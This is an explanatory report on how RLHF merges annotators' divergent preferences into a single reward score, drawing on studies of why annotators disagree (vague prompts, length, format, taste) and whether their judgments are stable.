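# Annotator disagreement and reward-model averaging: does preference data reduce diverse user wants to one house style?

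## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgments of its answers. A developer shows paid annotators two responses to the same prompt, asks which is better, and trains the model to write more responses of the kind they preferred. The method became widely known with ChatGPT in late 2022. Its effects are easiest to see in the length and warmth of a chatbot's answers, and in whether they are written as paragraphs or as lists under headings.

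Annotators often disagree about how a response should be written. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One candidate response used 356 words to go through a numbered list of factors to consider, while the other used 53 words to explain that the choice depends on personal preference. The annotators split over which was better. It is hard to call either camp wrong, because a first-time buyer with an evening to think might well want the factors and someone already at the counter probably would not.

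A developer has to turn splits like this one into something a training algorithm can use, usually by giving each response a single score. The question is whether this reduces many different wants to one house style, meaning a default tone, length, format and way of reading requests that the model uses for nearly everyone.

### Collecting the comparisons

Preference judgments come late in training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of documents, which makes it good at continuing documents but poor at answering people. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then ran on into calendar trivia and stray web text, an example from Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers next show the model good example answers, a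 stage called supervised fine-tuning, and it begins to reply to requests. Comparisons come after that because most people can pick the better of two answers far more easily than they can write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

For each prompt, the developer samples two or more candidate responses and asks annotators to choose among them. A prompt, two of its responses and the judgments on them form a preference pair. The method of collecting judgments differs between two public datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four annotators compared the two responses in each pair directly. They could call a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated each response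 separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the preference is inferred from the difference between the two ratings.

The developer must then decide how to record disagreement. Suppose three of four annotators prefer the short necklace reply. The developer can keep all four judgments and train on each, or can record only that the short reply won, which is called a majority-vote label and is common. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats preference training as a kind of voting, reports that many prominent deployments take the majority vote on purpose and discard the size of the split as noise. Some datasets leave out contested samples altogether. The original release of HelpSteer2 omitted those on which annotators disagreed most, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them in order to study them.

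### Fitting a score to the judgments

Developers can't ask people to judge every response a model might write, so they use the judgments they collect to train a reward model, which takes any prompt and response and returns a numerical score. It is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by a small scoring layer. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers (8,192 of them for a LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters), and the score is a weighted sum of that list. The reward model receives no information about the person asking unless the prompt contains it.

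To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the short necklace reply scores 1.5 and the long one 0.4, the gap of 1.1 gives the short reply a 75% chance of winning a comparison. With equal scores the chance is 50%. A Bradley–Terry score means nothing by itself, because the prediction depends only on the gap between two scores. Adding 100 to both scores would leave every prediction the same.

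Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each judgment, take the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made, take its logarithm, flip the sign, and add up the results:

Loss = −Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The four necklace judgments split three to one. At a gap of 1.1, each of the three annotators in the majority adds 0.29 to the loss and the dissenter adds 1.39, for a total of about 2.25. Closing the gap to zero raises the total to 2.77, and widening it to 3 raises it to 3.19. The loss is lowest at the gap that reproduces the three-to-one split, which is about 1.1. If one majority-vote label replaces the four judgments, the loss is 0.29 at a gap of 1.1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. The dissenter's judgment no longer limits the gap. In practice, the gap stays limited because the same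 weights must also score thousands of other pairs and because training stops at some point.

Even when a developer keeps every judgment, a 75% prediction for the short answer fits two populations equally well. In one, three people in four firmly want short answers and the fourth firmly wants long ones. In the other, everybody mildly prefers the short answer but picks the long one a quarter of the time through haste or indifference. The formula is usually read as describing the second population. Halpern and colleagues describe the standard approach as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth.

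Datasets with ratings allow a different method, regression. The reward model predicts the 1-to-5 rating directly, and training minimises the squared difference between prediction and rating. These scores are meaningful on their own because they use the annotators' scale. But the prediction that minimises squared error is the average rating. If three annotators give the long necklace reply 5, 4 and 1, the best single prediction is 3.3, a middling score that matches none of their judgments. Some developers combine the two methods, as NVIDIA did for its Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B reward model.

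### Training the model against the score

The language model under training is called the policy, because for each prompt it amounts to a probability distribution over possible responses. The developer has it write many responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left to run freely, this goes wrong. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that moves far enough from its starting point will find responses that score well for bad reasons. So the objective includes a penalty for drift:

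maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses y to prompts x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy π has moved from the model it started as, π_base, and is zero when the two are identical. Throughout this report, a larger β means stronger optimisation for the score, because it shrinks the penalty on this divergence. Liu and colleagues write τ for the number that multiplies the penalty, so their τ equals 1/β. Many other papers use β for that multiplier, so in those papers a larger β means weaker optimisation.

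If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each response would be proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β·r). The two necklace replies have a reward gap of 1.1. If the starting model was equally likely to write either, the trained policy at β = 1 would favour the short reply by 3 to 1, the same ratio as the annotators. At β = 5, with the same annotators and reward model, it would favour the short reply by about 245 to 1. Real training only approximates this optimum, commonly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

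Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It uses the relation above in reverse. Because the best policy follows from the scores, a response's score can be inferred from how much more likely the policy is to produce it than it was at the start of training. DPO puts these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Like the two-stage method, it assumes that one score per response can account for everyone's choices, so an objection to that assumption applies equally to both.

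### How much human judgment is left in the pipeline

Labels can also come from an LLM judge, a language model that a developer prompts to do an annotator's job by choosing between two responses or scoring one. Developers use judges to produce training labels and, even more, to evaluate finished models. Judges appeal mostly because they are cheaper than people. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. The best-known early use in training is Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model picks the response that better fits a written principle.

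A third kind of signal does not depend on opinion. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its tests. Lambert says that most current innovation in post-training is happening here and in related work on reasoning. Preference tuning is still used, but for a narrower job, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. If anything, this makes the question about house style more pressing, because tests that show whether a function works cannot determine how long its explanation should be.

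The laboratories' own documents confirm that they still use human preferences in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that training also used synthetic data from other models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists human-preference data among the post-training material, alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning data. Neither company gives proportions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a paper on the variety of users' preferences, describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF and notes that they disclose little about the process. In a November 2026 version of the book, Lambert judges that cheaper alternatives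 have clearly not replaced human data altogether.

So human labels matter, though outsiders cannot measure how much. AI labels do not solve the problem of disagreement either. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Four people may split three to one over a necklace, but one judge model asked four times will probably choose the same option each time, leaving no disagreement to record.

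### Four claims

The argument that preference data produces a house style runs through four claims:

1. Annotators disagree largely because they want different things. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements they examined to vague prompts and to differing tastes in style, with plain error a smaller part.
2. A standard reward model merges those wants into one score. Under ideal conditions a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative.
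3. Training on the merged score gives nearly everyone the same style.
4. Clarifying questions lose out in the process, so the model guesses what an ambiguous request means when it could have asked.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next. If annotators disagree mainly because they are tired or careless, averaging their judgments is right, and the merged score is a better guide than any one of them. If they do want different things, merging their judgments could still be fairly harmless under weak optimisation, as the 3-to-1 policy at β = 1 suggests. A house style could also exist without preference data causing it. Liu and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning already teaches a model a response style before annotators compare anything, so the third claim needs evidence that the preference stage narrows the range further.

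The claim about clarifying questions starts with the least support. Zhang and colleagues found six underspecified prompts in a benchmark where one of the competing models replied with a clarifying question. An LLM judge marked that reply the loser in five of the six. The sample is very small, and the judge was scoring finished models, not training one. The claim is still plausible because an annotator comparing a question with a full answer has to judge the value of an exchange that hasn't happened yet.

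## What annotators disagree about: vague requests, length and style

The evidence that annotators want different things comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues, who read disagreements like the one over the necklaces and labelled each with its likely causes. The strength of that evidence depends on what they counted as a disagreement and on how well an outsider can tell why two people chose differently.

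### How often annotators split

For MultiPref, 189 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for online research participants, judged about 225 pairs each. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a re-analysis of the dataset's individual labels, reports that two of the four annotators on every pair were ordinary crowdworkers and two were screened experts. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) instead used about 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States. It took over 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, and left out prompts that were not in English or contained code.

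Zhang and colleagues count a pair as diverging if annotators favour different responses and at least one favours its choice more than slightly. In HelpSteer2, a one-point gap between an annotator's two ratings counts as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. For example, a pair doesn't count if two annotators slightly prefer A, one slightly prefers B and one calls a tie, but it would if any of the first three had a stronger preference. By this rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. These include the 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs in which each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

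The gap between 39% and 24% is poor evidence that HelpSteer2's annotators were more like-minded, because larger panels split more often. If each annotator independently has a 75% chance of choosing the short necklace reply, three annotators will split 56% of the time and four will split 68%. HelpSteer2 began with three annotators per sample and added two more only when the first three were far apart on helpfulness.

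Zhang and colleagues also report an agreement statistic, quadratic weighted Cohen's κ:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement between annotators was low but clearly better than chance, with a κ of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. κ is based on the average squared distance between two annotators' labels, compared with the average if the same labels were paired at random. The observed average was 73% of the random one for MultiPref and 61% for HelpSteer2. Because the distances are squared, two annotators at opposite ends of the five-point scale, from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better", count 16 times as much as two who are one step apart.

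A developer can raise measured agreement considerably by choosing which ratings to keep. In HelpSteer2, κ for the helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 at first to 0.791 in the version that Wang and colleagues released. They and their vendor clarified the guidelines, including how to judge helpfulness when a prompt's instructions are unclear. They also kept only the three ratings that agreed most for each response, removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and dropped about 10% of samples because the remaining ratings still differed too much. In all, they discarded about half of the annotations. These figures describe ratings of single responses, so they are not strictly comparable with the 0.389, but they show how filtering can make a dataset look more unanimous than its annotators were. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences may have reflected individual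 preference.

Hiring experts doesn't remove the disagreement either. Jha found that the two experts on a MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The two groups' majorities differed about as often when one model was much stronger as when the models were closely matched, so close calls don't fully explain the disagreement.

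### Ten causes

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they assigned the same causes.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Task underspecification | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": a speech in character, or a database command prompt | 20% | 22% |
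| Response style | Verbosity | A gold or a silver necklace: 356 words, or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | Chongqing and Chengdu hot pots: numbered points of comparison, or a heading for each city | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky": two different nonsense verses | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | Schrödinger's cat: an account that brings in the Copenhagen interpretation, or a plainer one | 10% | 10% |
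| Refusals | Safety | Physically disciplining a pet: an objection, or a list of acceptable ways | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | A sum in garbled spelling: "not possible to evaluate", or an attempt at it | 4% | 4% |
| | Comply or refuse | A video game about overthrowing the US government: a refusal, or enthusiasm | 5% | 4% |
| | Two kinds of refusal | A loaded question about Latinos: two ways of rejecting its premise | 20% | 0% |
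| Errors | Errors in a response | A question in number theory: one response names an unsuitable algorithm | 14% | 24% |

One pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to 161% in the MultiPref column and 162% in the HelpSteer2 column, or about 1.6 causes per pair. Some of the overlap comes from refusals, because a refusal on safety grounds can count once for its reason and again for the kind of response it was compared with. More of it comes from responses that differ in several ways at once. For example, a longer answer usually has more headings and lists too.

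The refusal rows probably reflect the prompts more than the annotators. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset, a collection built around harmful requests, while HelpSteer2's annotators were instructed to flag unsafe content. American crowdworkers very likely disagree somewhat about safety.

"Errors" here means mistakes in the responses, not mistakes by annotators. For instance, a response might offer the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers, to someone who needs a generator of a multiplicative group. Hardly anyone wants a wrong answer. In HelpSteer2, for example, ratings of correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. Annotators disagree about errors because some miss the mistake, or because they differ over how much it spoils the rest of the response.

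Disagreements about aesthetic taste are the easiest to blame on carelessness, since nobody can show that one nonsense poem is better than another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) offers some evidence against that explanation. Its annotators compared creative writing from models that reason before answering with writing from models that don't. One annotator favoured the reasoning models in 70% to 80% of comparisons on most qualities, while another favoured them in only 37% overall. The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each annotator's choices to see which qualities best predicted that person's overall preference. The annotators weighted the qualities differently, but each did so coherently.

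### Different tasks and different tastes

When a task is underspecified, annotators interpret the request differently, and each response is a sound answer to one of those interpretations. In a style disagreement, they agree on the task but differ over how the answer should be written. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine each annotator summarizing in one sentence what the user wanted. If the summaries differ, the prompt was underspecified, whereas if they match, the annotators disagree about style.

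The prompt involving PostgreSQL, a database system, fits this test well. One response was a first-person speech about being robust and scalable. The other printed the line at which a database waits for a command. An annotator who expected role-play in conversation and one who expected a simulated terminal would write different sentences, and no amount of trimming the speech would satisfy the second annotator. The pair could also hide a style disagreement. The terminal response ended with "Now what?", and someone who wanted a terminal might still mark it down for its tone.

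It is harder to tell why an annotator prefers one answer to a vague question when the answers also differ in length. Suppose a user asks how to get rid of moles. Response A covers both garden moles and skin moles in 400 words, while response B covers only garden moles in 120. An annotator who picks B may be sure the user means garden moles, or may just dislike long answers. A researcher could separate these motives by cutting A to 120 words, still covering both kinds of mole, and repeating the comparison. An annotator who switches to A was objecting to its length, while one who still picks B has a firm reading of the question. With only the original pair, the researcher would have to record both as possible causes.

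Complexity doesn't fit neatly under style, because the right level depends on what the user already knows. The user who asked about Schrödinger's cat had overheard the phrase and wasn't sure what it meant. Two annotators could agree on how to explain physics to a beginner but disagree about how much of a beginner this user was. Annotators usually judge on behalf of a stranger, so some apparent differences in taste will be different guesses about the stranger.

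*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) defines underspecification more broadly, including the desired length, format and level of detail among the things a query can leave out. On that definition, nearly every style disagreement is also a case of underspecification, because the user could have asked for 50 words and no bullet points. The narrower definition, which excludes these preferences, is more useful here because a single clarifying question may settle which kind of mole someone means, whereas a taste for short answers applies to every request.

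Prompts with two distinct meanings are also rare. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five benchmarks, allowing more than one label per query. It labeled 1.87% as ambiguous, like "What is a transformer?", 18.27% as incomplete, like a question about the best team in "the league", and 76.17% as open-ended, meaning that many detailed answers would do. Annotators may agree on what an open-ended request is asking for and still disagree about length and layout, which may be why style came up much more often than underspecification in Zhang and colleagues' pairs.

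If vague requests caused much of the disagreement, annotators should agree more once the missing details are filled in. Malaviya and colleagues tested this on queries that three language models all classified as needing more context. Some evaluators saw only the query and two responses. Others also saw follow-up questions with answers, such as whether a person asking if coffee is healthy has hypertension. With the extra context, agreement among human evaluators rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points. This gain is modest, especially since the follow-up answers could also specify things like length and level of detail. But the context was machine-written and may often have missed the point on which people differed.

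The modest gain is compatible with the taxonomy. Underspecification was a cause in about a fifth of diverging pairs, or roughly 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, so removing it entirely would leave most of the disagreement. Malaviya and colleagues asked evaluators for their reasons and found that context made them rely on surface properties such as style 5 to 7 points less often. The two kinds of disagreement are therefore not fully independent. People who can't tell what the user wanted may fall back on how the answer looks.

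### Longer answers win on average, and people still disagree about length

Researchers have known for years that annotators tend to favour longer responses on average, but individual annotators can still disagree a great deal. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators always choose the longer of two answers and 40 always choose the shorter. The longer answer wins 60% of the votes, yet two annotators picked at random will disagree about 48% of the time. The highest possible rate is about 50%, which occurs when annotators are evenly split and have no average preference for length.

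HelpSteer2 comes close to that last case. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between verbosity and helpfulness ratings, but Zhang and colleagues named verbosity as a cause in 44% of the dataset's diverging pairs. The comparison is rough, because the correlation comes from the filtered release and the 44% from pairs with the discarded annotations restored. Still, a developer who looked only at the correlation would conclude that length hardly mattered to anyone.

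Public voting sites show a clearer average preference. On Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a statistical model to 115,396 of these votes to estimate the average taste for each feature of a response and how much users vary around it. For a user with average tastes, a response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time if everything else, including accuracy, is equal. Only 9% of users prefer shorter responses. Users disagree much more about tables and emoji. A response with a table wins 54% of the time with the average user, but 42% of users prefer responses without one, and 46% dislike emoji.

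The 9% seems to conflict with verbosity's place at the top of the taxonomy. One explanation is that, with a 60% win rate for longer answers, two users with exactly the average taste for length would still disagree about a pair 48% of the time, because other influences that the model treats as chance also affect each vote. Preferences also vary with the request, and the longer answer's win rate rises to 66% on some kinds of prompt. Lasting opposition to long answers may therefore be uncommon even though people often disagree about a particular one. The 9% is also an estimate from a bell curve fitted to separate votes, without following individual users. Fradkin and colleagues warn that the curve's spread may partly reflect one person wanting different things on different occasions.

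It is hard to say how much of the average preference is for length itself. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. They analysed length, formatting and language together, adjusting for which model wrote each response. A response one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% better odds of winning, and one with a standard deviation more bold text had 11% better odds. Those effects are small, raising a 50% chance of winning to about 52% and 53%. Extra length improved the odds by 45% among shorter answers but by only 6% among answers that were already long, which looks more like a wish for enough detail than a wish for length. Bold text was associated with winning in requests for advice and summaries, but not detectably in translations.

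Votes like these can't show whether presentation wins people over or only accompanies better content. *JudgmentBench* (2026), in which annotators compared outputs of different quality levels, has the same problem, because about 66% of their above-chance preference for the better output was associated with length. An experiment can test the effect of presentation more directly by changing one feature and holding the rest as steady as possible. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, for example by adding redundant phrases, and asked three people to judge each pair. Across length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the average correlation between the feature and people's choices was slightly negative, at −0.12. Lists were an exception, as people favoured them more strongly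 in these controlled pairs than in a sample of ordinary preference data, where responses with list formatting beat those without it 65.5% of the time.

Arena and Compar:IA both adjust their rankings for style by default, and Arena has done so since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a smaller voting study that uses the same correction. The correction estimates how much voters reward length and formatting on average, then removes that amount from each model's rating. This can keep a model from rising on length alone, but it can't satisfy voters with opposite tastes because it applies a single estimate to all of them. The estimate can also vary between stages of voting. For length, *RSI Arena* obtained 0.17 in one stage, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and 0.39 in the next.

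### How much weight the percentages can bear

The shares in the taxonomy are rough. Zhang and colleagues do not state outright which pairs they come from, but all except one are even numbers, as they would be with 50 pairs per dataset. The exception, 5%, cannot come from 50 pairs. With a sample of 50, the 38% for verbosity in MultiPref would be 19 pairs, consistent with a true share from about 26% to 52%. The difference between 20% and 32% for format could easily be chance. The broad ordering still holds, with style well ahead of underspecification in both datasets.

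The labels also involve judgment. When the three authors labelled the new pairs independently, κ for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. With credit for partly matching sets, agreement was 0.68 and 0.62. That is respectable for a list of ten overlapping causes, and higher than the annotators' own agreement on the responses. But the three inferred the causes from the responses and never asked the annotators, so their agreement doesn't show that they found the annotators' reasons.

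This problem is worse because Zhang and colleagues labelled only pairs on which annotators split, with no matching set on which they agreed. If the two responses also differed noticeably in length in 40% of unanimous pairs, then finding a length difference in 40% of diverging pairs would not suggest that length caused the split. The taxonomy lists plausible causes, but a comparison with unanimous pairs is needed to show which of them make disagreement more likely.

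*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked which parts of the responses people read while choosing between them. Annotators tended to skip the later parts, so they may be judging long answers after reading only part of them. The researchers did not find that reading less was associated with more disagreement. Long, looping reading paths were associated with disagreement, and re-reading with agreement. The researchers suggest that such traces could help separate differences of opinion from low confidence and poor annotation.

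No other group appears to have replicated the taxonomy on new data, partly because few datasets allow it. Jha looked for other datasets in which several people judged the same pair and found few. PRISM, a large collection of conversations and ratings from a varied group of participants, has only one participant per conversation, so no two people judge the same item. The standard release of HelpSteer2 contains only averaged scores, which is why Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotations for both of their datasets.

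The taxonomy also has no category for an annotator who was tired, hurried or indifferent. If someone clicks the wrong button on a pair with one longer response, the split will look like a disagreement over verbosity. So the percentages cannot show how much of the disagreement is noise, even though Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of it reflects individual preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varies by degree across annotators, with no separate group of bad annotators to remove. A researcher needs more than one judgment from the same person to distinguish a preference from a mistake.

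## Different wants or unstable judgments

Disagreement between annotators shows that they want different things only if each of them already had a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers have largely skipped the question of whether annotators do, although survey researchers have studied such questions for sixty years. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference only when asked, so they choose differently when a treatment's 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate.

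Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is plainly better, but they worry about judgments that are vague, unfamiliar or tied to values.

### Four things a label can record

They sort labels into four kinds and recommend a different treatment for each. The examples below come from PRISM, whose participants scored chatbot replies out of 100 and sometimes saw the same reply again.

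| What the label records | One person's scores for one reply | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No preference (a "non-attitude") | A correct answer about burying a geocache: 89 and 15 | Drop the label or give it less weight |
| A preference built on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret the answer with caution |
| A fault in the measurement | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
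| A real preference, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

The treatments conflict. Suppose again that 75% of annotators choose the short necklace reply. This could happen if half of all annotators firmly want it and the other half have no view and click at random. Dropping the random clickers would then leave a unanimous vote, and the model should learn to always write the short reply. But if a quarter of annotators firmly want the long reply, a developer who drops their votes as noise removes a real want from the data.

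Preferences built on the spot are a difficult case because they carry some information. If someone would choose A over B on 75% of occasions, Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a developer can defensibly train on that as a weak preference. The problem arises when choices vary with something the model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the instructions or which response came first. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found no bias towards the first or second response, so order effects are not inevitable.

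In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice if their choices were switched. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot responses and explained half of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants didn't object in 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

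This casts more doubt on annotators' explanations than on their choices. The explanation page showed only one response, and Wu never asked anyone to choose again, so the participants might well have made the same choice a second time. Still, the finding suggests that asking annotators for their reasons is not enough to tell different wants from unstable judgments.

### Two scores from one person

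Ghafouri and colleagues looked for direct evidence of instability in PRISM by finding cases where one participant had scored nearly the same item twice. In 136 of the 683 pairs they found (20%), the two scores differed by 15 points or more. One participant scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A stable preference seems unlikely to explain those scores. The setting may explain a little of the variation, because PRISM participants rate replies from several models side by side at the start of a conversation, and a plain greeting could look worse next to a livelier one.

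The 20% is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, so in about half the pairs the participant scored two answers that differed at least slightly. Requiring the same model as well leaves 44 pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues don't say how many strictly identical items participants scored consistently, so readers can't calculate a proper test–retest rate from these figures.

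The rate also depends heavily on choices the researchers made. In a robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, 55% differed by 15 points or more at the same similarity threshold. That pool probably includes different models' answers to one prompt, which people ought to score differently. With a looser similarity threshold, the figure was 54%, but it fell to 21% when the researchers replaced the 15-point cutoff with twice each person's typical variation.

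They then classified the 44 strictest cases by hand, judging 25 (57%) to be non-attitudes, 14 to be preferences built on the spot, four to be measurement faults and one to be a real but unsettled preference. The researchers had already selected these cases for inconsistency, so the 57% can't be read as the share of all labels that express no preference. The classification also depended on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the item. Eighteen of the 44 were greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries, and all 18 were classified as non-attitudes, almost by definition.

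In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, which made it possible to test whether a person's rating changed with a prompt's wording. The researchers found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three pairs equivalent. For those three pairs, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to much the same request in different words.

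Whether the prompts in a pair are equivalent is partly a matter of opinion, and a single researcher decided it. In another of the three pairs, one prompt asked how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and the other asked for "detailed steps". Someone could reasonably consider the second more dangerous. Large gaps were much rarer (5%) on a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

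Unstable ratings matter more if they change the verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated annotation panels by repeatedly drawing five people per PluriHarms prompt and taking the majority view on whether the prompt was harmful. They report that leaving out inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix counts 17 flipped prompts with panels from only the more consistent half of annotators and 11 with panels from only the less consistent half, so the 18.6% may combine both counts.

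In this simulation, "inconsistent" also has a different meaning, which is that a person's ratings spread widely within one theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who finds some privacy prompts harmless and others alarming looks inconsistent, while someone who rates them all as very harmful looks consistent. That could partly explain why the more consistent half rated harm about 13 points higher on average. If the difference is real, its direction matters, because random errors would cancel out in a large panel but a lean towards permissiveness would not.

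It is unclear how far these findings apply to style. The evidence consists of ratings, many of them about harm or contested values, whereas most preference training uses choices between two responses. People use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, found that the share of ratings at either end of a five-point scale ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. The experts' rankings agreed more when they compared items in pairs. The 20% and 16.7% figures may therefore overstate how often someone would switch between a long and a short answer. However, few people have a considered position on bullet points, and weak preferences change easily.

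Carelessness is the simplest alternative explanation, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. They also report that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of it, so a developer can't screen for it in advance and would have to build repeated items into the task. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, which would catch people who answer at random but miss a problem unrelated to randomness.

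### Steady but different readings of "helpful"

An annotator can be consistent and still interpret the question differently from other annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Because each would give the same answer next month, repeating the question can't expose the difference. They therefore recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria, or checking statistically whether an item works differently for different groups. They say that if interpretation is the problem, the developer should improve the question rather than personalise the model.

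That advice is sound when the developer wants to measure a particular quality, such as whether answers are informative. It is less convincing when the developer wants to learn what people want from an assistant. Someone who thinks a helpful reply to bad news is a comforting one has told the developer something about the help they want, and a stricter definition of helpfulness would suppress it.

Annotators who follow the instructions against their own taste give labels that don't reflect what they want. Someone might prefer the short necklace reply but choose the long one because they think "helpful" in the guidelines means thorough. A developer could check for this by asking annotators which reply in a pair is more helpful and which they would rather receive. If the answers often differ, the wording is at fault. The developer could also split "helpful" into parts and ask which reply is more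 informative and which is warmer. Annotators who agree on those parts but still choose differently overall want different things.

Existing data provide only limited evidence on whether annotators want different things or make unstable judgments. *Tracing How Annotators Think* recorded whether people chose a response for being more helpful, more accurate, more concise or less harmful. Having a reason in common had a borderline association with agreement (p = 0.055). Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of Arena voters put no weight on the study's measure of accuracy, while a voter at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. Some of the 16% may have a different idea of a good answer, but others may not have checked the facts. The estimate also depends on the model's assumption that nobody prefers inaccuracy.

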